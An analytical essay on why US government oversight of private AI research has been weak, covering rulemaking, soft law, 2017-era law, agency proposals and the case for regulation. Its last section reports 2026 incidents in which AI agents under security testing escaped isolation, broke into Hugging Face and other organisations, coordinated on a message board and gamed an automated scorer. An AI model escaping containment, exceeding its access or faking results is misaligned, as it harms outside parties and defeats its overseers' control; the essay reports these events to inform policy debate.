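# Regulatory capture and the weakness of government oversight of private AI research in the United States

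## How the United States regulates a technology, and where AI research fits

Private companies design and train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States, largely with their own money. In 2017 almost no American law specifically addressed that research. Presidents, legislators and the companies have since tried various controls, many of them voluntary or short-lived. One explanation for the weakness of government oversight is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes public rules to serve its own interests. Other explanations are that agencies lack the staff and legal powers, that officials sincerely prefer light regulation, or that political conflict blocks new law. Understanding how a rule becomes binding on a company helps in judging between these explanations.

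### From statute to rule

A binding federal rule normally starts when Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over some subject. The agency then writes detailed rules and enforces them, but it has to stay within that power, which may be broad or narrow. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* gives an example of narrow power. Under a 2007 energy statute, the Environmental Protection Agency sets yearly volumes of renewable fuel within strict limits that Congress fixed.

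Congress delegates in this way mainly because agencies have technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, a guide by Congress's own research staff. The default procedure, known as rulemaking, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946:

1. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites the statute that gives it authority.
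2. Anyone with an interest may comment, typically for at least 30 days.
3. The agency reviews the comments and may change its draft.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments. With some exceptions, the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews "significant" rules before publication, both as drafts and in final form. If a rule is economically significant, the agency writing it must also show that the benefits justify the costs.

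The finished rule binds everyone as a statute would. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that an agency making such a rule "stands in the place of Congress and makes law". Courts can strike a rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. They can also order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Congress can overturn a rule by a fast-track resolution or withhold the money to enforce it.

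An agency worried about how companies train AI models therefore cannot write a rule about training unless a statute covers the subject. The procedure also allows an affected company to file comments, sue, or ask members of Congress to intervene. The company's critics can do most of the same things, so doing them is not in itself a sign of capture.

### Executive orders, soft law, lawsuits and the states

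An executive order is an instruction from the president, chiefly to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it gives the president no power over private companies beyond what the Constitution or a statute already provides. The main example for AI is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed over 50 agencies to take more than 100 actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden also used the Defense Production Act, an older statute on industry and national defence, to require developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on training, testing and data ownership. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

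Soft law means guidelines, pledges and standards that no court or agency can enforce as law. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, belongs here: a company may follow it or ignore it. Soft law has been popular even with legislators. Many of the AI bills in Congress from 2023 to mid-2025, the Congressional Research Service found, emphasised voluntary guidelines and reports of companies' own evaluations, rather than prohibitions or independent testing. (A pledge can gain some legal weight indirectly, for instance if a company advertises it to customers and a consumer-protection agency treats the breach as deception.)

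Liability applies after a product has harmed someone. The injured person sues the maker, and a court decides, mostly under state law on negligence and defective products, whether the maker must pay. The prospect of paying may make a company more careful beforehand. But the person suing needs an injury and some way of tracing it to the company, which is hard if the conduct was an experiment that nobody outside the company saw.

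States can also pass their own laws, and they have been more active on AI than Congress. By late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills that year containing the term AI, though that count includes commemorative resolutions and study groups. California and Colorado had already enacted laws that bind private developers, on matters such as marking AI-generated content and protecting consumers.

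Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. An executive order can preempt state law only where the president has authority from the Constitution or a statute. If California required a developer to report a serious accident within 15 days, and Congress then passed a law allowing 30, the developer's deadline would depend on the type of preemption. Under floor preemption, the federal law is a minimum and stricter state laws survive, so the developer would still have 15 days. If Congress preempted stricter state laws too, the developer would have 30. Congress could also preempt state laws without setting a federal requirement, in which case the developer would not have to report the accident at all.

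### The public bodies involved

A handful of institutions recur in the history of AI oversight:

- Congress passes statutes and controls agency budgets; of the hundreds of bills since 2017 that mention AI, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates science policy among agencies.
- The Department of Commerce contains both CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls.
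- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair competition.
- The states legislate through their own assemblies and governors, and their attorneys general bring cases.

### Five stages at which a rule could apply

An AI company's work runs from a first idea to a product that customers use. A rule could apply at any stage, and different stages call for different rules.

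| Stage | What the company or its customers do | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Staff choose methods, collect data and run small experiments | Review of hazardous experiments before they start |
| Training | The company runs a large computation that produces the model | Notice to the government of very large runs |
| Internal use | Staff test the model and use it in their own work, such as writing code | Security against theft; reports of accidents |
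| Release | The company sells access to the model or publishes it | Safety tests before launch; labels on AI output |
| Use by customers | A bank, hospital or private person applies the model to a task | Fair lending decisions; accuracy in diagnosis |

Private AI research here means the first three rows, as carried out by companies without federal research grants. Most American law applies to the last two rows. The Congressional Research Service sorts federal approaches into regulation of the technology itself, regulation of its use across the economy, and regulation of its use within particular sectors. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2023 bill, would have made large companies assess the effects of automated decisions on consumers in areas such as credit and housing. Other bills dealt with AI in finance, elections or health care. Existing agency powers mostly work in the same way.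 For example, a bank regulator has authority over a lending model because a bank lends with it, but has no particular authority over the laboratory that trained it.

This is partly deliberate. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force recommended that Congress keep regulating AI by sector and proceed in small steps. The European Union's AI Act is much broader than anything Congress has passed, but it also exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development.

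Still, a rule triggered by a sale or a consumer decision has little effect on a model that a company trains and uses only internally. To regulate such a model, legislators have to regulate the technology directly and specify which models the law covers.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Lawmakers usually target frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. This is an awkward legal definition because the frontier moves and capability is hard to measure before a model exists. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy.

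Biden's 2023 order initially required reporting when a company used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) to train a model, and American bills have often used the same figure since. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years of continuous running to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. A university laboratory is therefore unlikely to cross the threshold, and a company that does will have planned and paid for it. The threshold appeals to regulators because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use.

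When Biden signed the order, the threshold was reportedly higher than any model in use had reached, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was just below it. By May 2025, the research group Epoch AI listed one model above the threshold, xAI's Grok-3, and many above a tenth of it. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more companies as training runs grow. It helps a regulator decide which models to examine, but it is a poor measure of danger, because engineers may find ways to get the same capability from less computation, and a dangerous model could then fall below it. The Congressional Research Service notes that technical criteria of this type may prove too rigid even in the short term.

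### Research rules that come with federal money

The United States regulates some scientific research closely, well before anyone sells a product. But many of those rules are conditions on federal funding, so a company that pays for its own research may never come under them. The long-standing rules on human subjects and on recombinant DNA both work this way, though they do not apply to exactly the same people.

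The federal rules on human subjects research are called the Common Rule because many agencies have adopted the same text. They require an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of a study, to approve covered research. The Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by an agency that has adopted the policy. Research can therefore be covered without federal funding. A company that tests a new drug on patients at its own expense, for example, still needs a review board's approval because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such trials. WCG's *Questions on regulations for process development and purchased human cells*, advice from a commercial ethics-review firm, states that the federal rules do not apply to privately funded activities that the FDA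 does not regulate, unless the organisation has chosen to adopt them.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can change people's political opinions, and tries it on a thousand volunteers. At a university with a federal grant for the study, a review board would have to approve the plan, unless the study fell into an exempt category. An AI company could run the same experiment with its own money and need no approval under the Common Rule. Institutions may volunteer for more. The Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, has long let American institutions extend their written commitment to all their human-subjects research, whoever pays for it. (HHS revised the commitment form in March 2026 and warns that its published guidance does not yet fully match.)

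The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, sets Guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together in the laboratory. Any public or private institution that receives NIH support for this type of work must follow the Guidelines in all its recombinant DNA research, including projects it pays for itself. A biotechnology company without such support is exempt, except that the Guidelines also cover some human trials of materials developed with NIH money. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding, or require advance approval of its projects, but these penalties have little effect on a company that wants nothing from NIH.

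NIH is now rewriting these rules without changing that feature. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, invited views until 19 October on a policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026) shows that the new policy would cover more hazards, including natural disease agents and toxins, but would remain a "term and condition of award" for institutions that NIH supports.

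If a federal science agency put equally strict safety conditions in its AI grants, they would bind universities but not a company that took no grant. The government can also set conditions for companies that sell to it. A 2022 law required the White House budget office to develop ways to ensure that federal AI contracts address privacy, civil rights and the protection of government data. A company can avoid such terms by not selling to the government.

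The federal government has recognised this gap in biology. The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (May 2025) called for a strategy to govern dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible) done without federal funds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that earlier policies had not covered such work. President Trump could not close the gap by order alone, and he asked officials to send him a legislative proposal within 180 days for any missing powers. The life-sciences policy that followed in July 2026 still works mainly through grants, although a law firm's summary, Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, also mentions monitoring of some privately funded research. Because the same gap exists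 in biology, where AI companies had no part in designing the rules, its existence in AI is weak evidence of capture.

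## What the law required of a private AI laboratory in 2017

A private AI laboratory in 2017 had duties under general laws on consumer protection, medical devices, vehicles, exports and injuries. Whether one of these laws applied depended mainly on what the company sold or promised, and to whom. *Ethics and Governance of AI and Robotics* (Bavitz, Holland and Nishi, 2018) surveyed American law for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in the summer of 2018 and found no coherent federal policy on AI, no national regulator and no binding federal case law.

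### Consumer protection

The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018), had the widest reach. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

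An AI company could break this law before it had an AI product. If it ran a photo app, promised to use customers' pictures only for storage, and then trained a face-recognition model on them, the FTC could bring a deception case. JURIST's *Will Washington Ever Get Around to Regulating Artificial Intelligence?* notes that in 2021 the FTC finalised a settlement with the app developer Everalbum over alleged misuse of facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete models it had built from users' photos.

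However, the FTC acts case by case and usually after the conduct has occurred. It must have reason to believe that a company has broken the law, issue a complaint, give at least 30 days' notice and hold a hearing before it can order the company to stop. The company can then appeal to a federal court. In general, the FTC can seek a fine only if the company disobeys a final order or knowingly breaks an FTC rule. Adjustments for inflation had raised the maximum fine from the statute's $10,000 per violation to about $40,000 by 2017, and each day of disobedience counts as a separate violation.

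The FTC would also have had little to object to if a company trained a model on public text without making promises or selling anything. The FTC Act covers a corporation only if it operates for its own profit or that of its members, so a genuine charity is largely outside it. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017.

Some privacy statutes could also apply. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), a paper by the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee, mentions the federal laws on health records, children's online data and financial customers' information. These laws restrict what particular companies may do with particular data, but they don't regulate how capable or dangerous the resulting model is.

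### Medical software and cars

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act, which President Obama signed on 13 December 2016, narrowed that power. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) sets out four types of software that are no longer devices:

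- software for running a health care facility, such as billing and appointments;
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with a disease;
- electronic patient records that meet certain conditions;
- software that transfers, stores or displays test results and similar data.

A fifth exclusion covers some software that advises doctors. According to Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, the reasoning was that it only supports a doctor who can check the basis of its advice.

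The exclusions for records and test results do not apply if the software is meant to interpret the data. The FDA could therefore regulate a program that searched chest scans for tumours, but might not be able to regulate one that only stored them. It can also regulate an excluded function if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely and follows a set procedure. The FDA continued to regulate medical AI after the Act, and in May 2018 it permitted the marketing of an algorithm that helps detect wrist fractures.

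This is the clearest case from the period of an industry obtaining a limit on a regulator's power over software, but it is only moderate evidence of capture. Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reported that lobbyists for medical software companies were "delighted" with the bill after more than three years of efforts in Congress. However, the FDA had not treated most of the administrative software as devices anyway, and the law firm Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* warned clients that the agency could still regulate many functions that support clinical decisions. *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)* (Sarata 2016) records majorities of 392 to 26 in the House and 94 to 5 in the Senate, but these votes add little evidence because the huge bill also covered medical research and mental health, so a member may have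 voted for it without any view on software.

Cars also had a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which could enforce vehicle safety standards and order recalls. In September 2016 its parent, the Department of Transportation, published a policy on automated vehicles with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and developers. The assessment was guidance, so companies could legally skip it. According to Thierer, a scholar at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, the department had considered approving automated vehicles before sale but took no formal action. The Trump administration's revised policy of September 2017 relied even more on voluntary measures.

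States had stricter rules for public roads. California required a permit to test automated cars there, and permit holders had to report collisions. This was probably the closest thing in 2017 to a duty to report AI accidents. Nationally, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, noted that the car industry had no system like aviation's for sharing safety data, and that only fatal accidents were consistently reported.

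Neither agency had authority over a general-purpose model whose maker did not intend it for use with patients or in vehicles. Even a company developing driving software could train it and test it in simulation without government approval.

### Exports, foreign investors and weapons

The Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for exporting certain goods, software and technical knowledge, depending on the item, the destination and the recipient. "Export" included revealing controlled technical knowledge to a foreign citizen inside the United States, so a laboratory could need a licence to share it with its own foreign staff. But two exclusions removed much AI research from these rules. One covered software and information that anyone could obtain without restriction. The other covered fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely,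 provided that the researchers had not accepted commercial or national security limits on publication.

A laboratory that kept its work secret could not rely on these exclusions. Still, the control lists contained little that described ordinary AI software in 2017, so the company would usually have needed a licence only for an embargoed country or a prohibited user or purpose. The result was odd. Sending a private copy of a model to one customer abroad could require a licence, whereas publishing it for the whole world generally would not. Congress told the executive branch to identify "emerging" technologies for control in August 2018, and BIS asked for comments that November on a list of candidates that included AI. (In 2026 the government would use export controls against a particular model.)

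A separate body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviewed deals that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. In 2017, companies generally did not have to notify the committee of a deal, but the president could block one that threatened national security. That September, President Trump blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, a chip company. A 2018 law extended the committee's reach to some minority investments. Because the review concerned ownership, a laboratory with only American investors had no reason to deal with the committee.

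The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, had been in force since 2012. Bavitz and colleagues quote its requirement that people use such weapons "with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war". It also required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive bound the Department of Defense, and a contract might require a supplier to meet its terms, but a company that did no defence work had no duties under it, even if its research could be useful in a weapon.

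### Lawsuits and contracts

Tort law, the law of liability for injuries, covered far more of the economy than any of these agencies did. A robot's maker could be liable for injuries caused by a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, while the user could be liable instead if misuse caused the injury. Bavitz and colleagues thought this system would easily handle most damage by the robots of the time, but they expected more trouble where the manufacturer was hard to identify or the damage was not physical.

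Suppose a laboratory gives away a language model, another company builds a financial advice service on it, and a customer loses money through bad advice. The customer has an obvious claim against the service but a much weaker one against the laboratory, which had no dealings with her and may have published the model with a disclaimer. Courts had also not settled whether software alone counted as a "product" under product liability law.

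Contracts created more definite duties. A company that rented computers, licensed a dataset or agreed to a website's terms had to follow the terms it had accepted. Copyright could also restrict training, though the law was unclear. Training on copyrighted works was already common, and Bavitz and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ben Sobel, who doubted that existing doctrine could both protect authors and leave room for innovation. A company owed these duties to the other party or the copyright owner, who could waive them. If the parties to a contract were satisfied, contract law gave the public no say in whether an experiment was safe.

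### What no law required

No federal law required a private laboratory to do any of the following because it was developing AI:

- obtain a licence or register with an agency;
- notify the government of a large training run;
- test a model for dangerous abilities before using or releasing it;
- let an independent auditor examine the model;
- report an accident or a near miss.

American agencies sometimes demanded information about algorithms. The Environmental Protection Agency made car manufacturers report certain algorithms used during emissions testing, and the Food and Drug Administration required companies to disclose or explain the algorithms in some medical devices. In both cases, Congress had already given the agency power over the product, but it had given no agency similar power over AI models in general.

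### One model, from experiment to customer

A hypothetical American company trains a large language model on web text in 2017. It takes no federal money and has no defence contracts. Its staff use the model internally for six months, and then the company publishes it for anyone to download.

| Stage | Duties that could arise | Steps that no AI law required |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Respect copyright, website terms and any privacy promises made to users | Registration, or ethical review of the experiments |
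| Training | Keep the contract with the company that rents out the computers | Notice to the government |
| Internal use | Obey employment law; keep controlled technology from foreign staff unless licensed | Safety tests, protection of the model against theft, accident reports |
| Release | Make truthful claims to consumers; check export rules for any part kept private | Government approval or an independent audit |
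| Use by customers | A lender must obey credit law; a maker of diagnostic software must satisfy the FDA; anyone injured may sue | Monitoring of customers by the original laboratory |

Suppose that during internal use an employee finds that the model writes very convincing fraudulent emails. The company has no general duty to tell anyone. It can keep using the model and can publish it without approval. If criminals then use it to defraud pensioners, the police can pursue the criminals. The pensioners could try to sue the company, but they would have to learn which model wrote the emails and persuade a court that the company was responsible for what strangers did with it. The FTC might investigate if the company had advertised the model as safe, or might argue that releasing it was unfair. Neither a lawsuit nor an FTC case would be straightforward, and both would come after the pensioners had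 lost their money.

If the company never published the model, the last two rows of the table would not apply, and the government might never know that the model existed.

### The White House report of October 2016

The Obama administration considered whether existing rules were adequate. Its science office held five public workshops in 2016 and received 161 responses to a request for information. The National Science and Technology Council then reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". Respondents thought agencies should adapt existing rules where necessary, as they were doing for cars.

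People have often treated that sentence as government policy, and Bavitz and colleagues present it as a suggestion in "federal guidelines", but in the original it summarises the comments. The Council's own advice was compatible with it but more qualified. It said officials should ask which risks AI adds to a product and which it reduces. If existing regulation covers a risk, they should first ask whether it is adequate. If new requirements would slow useful innovation, they should try to lower the cost without harming safety or fair competition.

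This advice works better for AI in a car than for research on a general model, because it starts from existing regulation and none covered the model. The report notes that commercial laboratories were regularly publishing their findings, but warns that competition might make them more secretive. The Council recommended that industry keep the government informed about its progress, including the likelihood of reaching important milestones soon, but it proposed no legal duty to do so. It also wanted agencies to recruit senior technical experts, whom it thought they needed to regulate AI well.

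The restraint rested partly on a forecast by Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, who wrote in the report's covering letter that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years. Someone who accepted that forecast had an honest reason to wait. The report also cites a survey of AI researchers in which half saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, though it cautions that such predictions are highly uncertain. In a 2016 interview quoted by Thierer, Obama said that early in a technology "a thousand flowers should bloom" and government should take a fairly light touch, but that it would need to become more involved as the technology matured.

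### The science office under Trump

CBS News reported in mid-2017 that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had run this work, had about 35 staff, compared with more than 100 under Obama, and that its science division had none. President Trump did not fill the post of director until January 2019. Congress had little in-house advice on technology because it had closed its own technology office in 1995.

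In May 2016 the Obama White House set up an interagency subcommittee to monitor AI milestones and report to senior officials. Bavitz and colleagues found that it had "languished" since the 2016 election. The Trump administration announced a new select committee on AI in May 2018. For much of the time between the election and that announcement, the government had neither a legal right to information about private training runs nor a very active group asking companies to volunteer it. The subcommittee's decline looks more like neglect, or a preference for smaller government, than the work of AI companies, because the White House science office declined too, which affected the many other subjects it advised on.

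### Proposals for an AI agency

Some people thought the government should build a regulator before it was needed. The lawyer Matthew Scherer made a detailed proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He argued that AI research is unusually hard to regulate in advance because it needs little visible infrastructure and its contributors may be scattered across many countries. Outsiders may also be unable to work out how even a finished system behaves.

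Scherer wanted Congress to create an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for the harm their systems caused even if they had been careful. Someone injured by a certified system would generally have to prove negligence. This difference would give companies a financial reason to seek certification. But the incentive depends on successful lawsuits, and even those deter little if the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

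Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm. The agency could set standards or require disclosure for some, and for a small class it would demand proof of safety and effectiveness before sale, as the FDA does with new drugs. It would also gather expertise otherwise scattered across many regulators. But because the strongest control would apply before sale, a model that a company used only internally could escape it unless Congress wrote the law to cover development as well.

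The best-known call for regulation came from Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and had helped to found OpenAI. In July 2017 he told a meeting of state governors that he had seen the most advanced AI and that "people should be really concerned about it", as JURIST quotes him. He argued that governments usually regulate after a series of disasters, which would be too late with AI. When Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, questioned why anyone would regulate before knowing what they were dealing with, Musk replied that a regulator's first job would be to learn what was going on in the field.

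An agency that only gathered information would have been a modest start. It would have answered Ducey's objection and filled the gap that the 2016 report had identified, without much burden on a laboratory with nothing to hide. But Musk did not offer a draft law or say which companies would have to report, so the governors had little to act on.

### The case for restraint

The simplest argument against new regulation was that AI could do only narrow tasks, so a law would have to guess at future dangers. Another was that existing law already covered AI's uses. Oren Etzioni, who led the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Gary Shapiro, who led the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, both told the House subcommittee that privacy rules should be tailored to individual applications. Shapiro had an obvious commercial interest in this position, but Etzioni's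 interest was less direct, so his agreement is a reason not to treat it as merely an industry line.

In 1997 the Clinton administration said that private companies should lead the development of the internet and that government should encourage self-regulation. Thierer argues that Obama and Trump both extended this policy to AI. The AI companies of 2017 benefited from the policy but cannot have created it, since it dates from the 1990s. Its supporters could point to the success of American internet companies. The comparison with the internet is less reassuring if, as Musk argued, some AI failures would be too large or sudden to correct afterwards.

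Finally, many officials worried about China. Hurd and Kelly cite a statement from the National Science Board, which helps run the main federal agency for basic science, that China could overtake the United States in total research spending by the end of 2018. They feared that American leadership in AI was no longer guaranteed. This is a good argument for funding research, but it supports lighter regulation only if the rules would slow American laboratories significantly. Requiring laboratories to notify the government of a training run probably would not have slowed them significantly.

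### Congress in 2017 and 2018

Congress did not take up the proposals for an agency. In December 2017, a bipartisan group introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI's economic opportunities and effects. The bill would have imposed no duties on developers, and it did not pass. Other bills of the time dealt with narrower subjects such as automated vehicles and worker retraining.

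Hurd and Kelly's paper of September 2018 drew on hearings that began that February. The two members recommended more federal research money, more training for workers and a review of existing privacy rules. On regulation they repeated the 2016 approach of checking whether existing rules cover a risk, and changing or adding to them if they do not. They also thought a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products should come before any new regulation.

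This condition was reasonable, because it is hard to write a good safety rule without a way to measure safety. But no such standard existed in 2018, and the paper set no deadline for one. It proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology take a leading role and that the government support private efforts. In practice, a company could oppose regulation because the measurements were not ready, but had no duty to help develop them. Some companies with an interest in AI, including the chip makers Nvidia and Intel, testified at the hearings. Academics also testified, and a civil liberties group sent a statement. All the witnesses wanted more research funding, and the members made that their chief recommendation.

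### Self-regulation

In the meantime, companies and researchers wrote rules for themselves. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to discuss good practice with one another and with outside groups. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles, including that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Many leading researchers signed the principles, but they did not provide for inspections or penalties.

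Such commitments could still change behaviour. Google published its own AI principles in June 2018, after controversy over the military use of its image-analysis software. But its management could revise them at any time, and they did not bind its competitors.

Bavitz and colleagues point out that American regulations already incorporate technical standards written by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that was then developing standards on bias, transparency and privacy in AI. They thought these AI standards would be strong candidates for incorporation too. If that happened, rules that companies' own engineers had helped write as voluntary guidance could become law.

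## Why a lack of regulation might matter

In 2017 a private laboratory could train and test a powerful AI model without telling the government. This was bad for the public only if rules would have done some good. The charge of regulatory capture also depends on whether rules would have helped, because an industry that blocks a useless rule has not turned the law against the public interest.

The case for regulating private AI research rests on five premises:

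1. Research can harm outsiders before a company sells anything.
2. Companies do not bear the full cost of the harm they risk.
3. Competition penalises a company that is careful alone.
4. Voluntary commitments do not fill the gap.
5. Government action would improve on its absence.

Events in 2026 confirmed that research can harm outsiders, and they weakened the case for relying on voluntary commitments. The arithmetic behind the claim about costs is sound for very large disasters, but nobody knows how likely those are. The evidence on competition is mixed, and whether the government would do better is still mostly a matter of judgement.

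### Harm before any product is sold

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, using software tools to pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI intended to keep them on isolated computers, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had no plans to release. A rule that applies only when a model is released would therefore not have covered that model.

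OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

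The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI later found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also got into the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

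OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited two non-profit research groups that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. Most of those that joined were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could make the answers look legitimate.

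The three investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The history of missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

Other developers had similar accidents. These are among the main ones in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026):

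| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during security tests | 30 July |
| Meta | Broke into another company during a security test | 5 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May during a security test | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June | 24 September |

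This is weaker evidence than four separate failures would be, because the same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, and it attributed Meta's accident to a fault Anthropic had already disclosed. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but that count includes cases in which models merely faked their results.

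Some critics say these were ordinary security lapses. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had basically cheated at its task. He may be right, but Hugging Face suffered a break-in either way. The cause matters more for deciding what a rule should require. If poor isolation was the whole problem, ordinary security standards would be enough. But OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

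Another fair objection is that nobody suffered a catastrophe. The Australian portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a speech quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that such events could easily occur in financial markets. His claim is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from much smaller harms.

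### Who pays for a disaster

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's research has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. But if the company has $50 billion in assets, its victims cannot recover more than that, so its expected liability is at most 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. Other people bear the rest, which is at least $950 million a year.

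A company may not pay for worthwhile precautions if its expected liability is less than the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the risk, preventing $500 million a year in expected harm. If it reduces the company's expected liability by only $25 million a year, a company that considered only its liability would refuse to buy it. A rule requiring the safeguard would leave society $300 million a year better off.

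The $50 million is a maximum because it assumes that the victims can identify the company and win in court. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. If OpenAI had not traced the attack to its own agents and come forward, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

The best objection is that a company has more to lose than the damages a court can award. A disaster could drive away its customers and destroy its market value. If investors value the company at $500 billion and would lose all of it, their expected loss is $500 million a year. The $200 million safeguard would then save them $250 million, so they would want the company to buy it. But the problem remains, because investors would still refuse a safeguard that cost $400 million, even though it would save society $500 million.

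Insurance has a similar limit. An insurer may require precautions before it covers a company, but policies normally cap payouts, and a company has little reason to insure against losses larger than it could ever pay. The government could require companies to buy more coverage, but that would be a form of regulation.

The argument applies only to disasters that would exceed a company's means. OpenAI can presumably afford to compensate Hugging Face, so limited assets give it no reason to be careless about accidents of that size. The incidents of 2026 also don't show how likely a trillion-dollar accident is. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can accept the arithmetic and still see no need for a rule.

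### The pressure of competition

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power. A company that does more of it than its rivals may release its models later and lose customers. If a rule makes every company do the same work, none of them falls behind the others by doing it.

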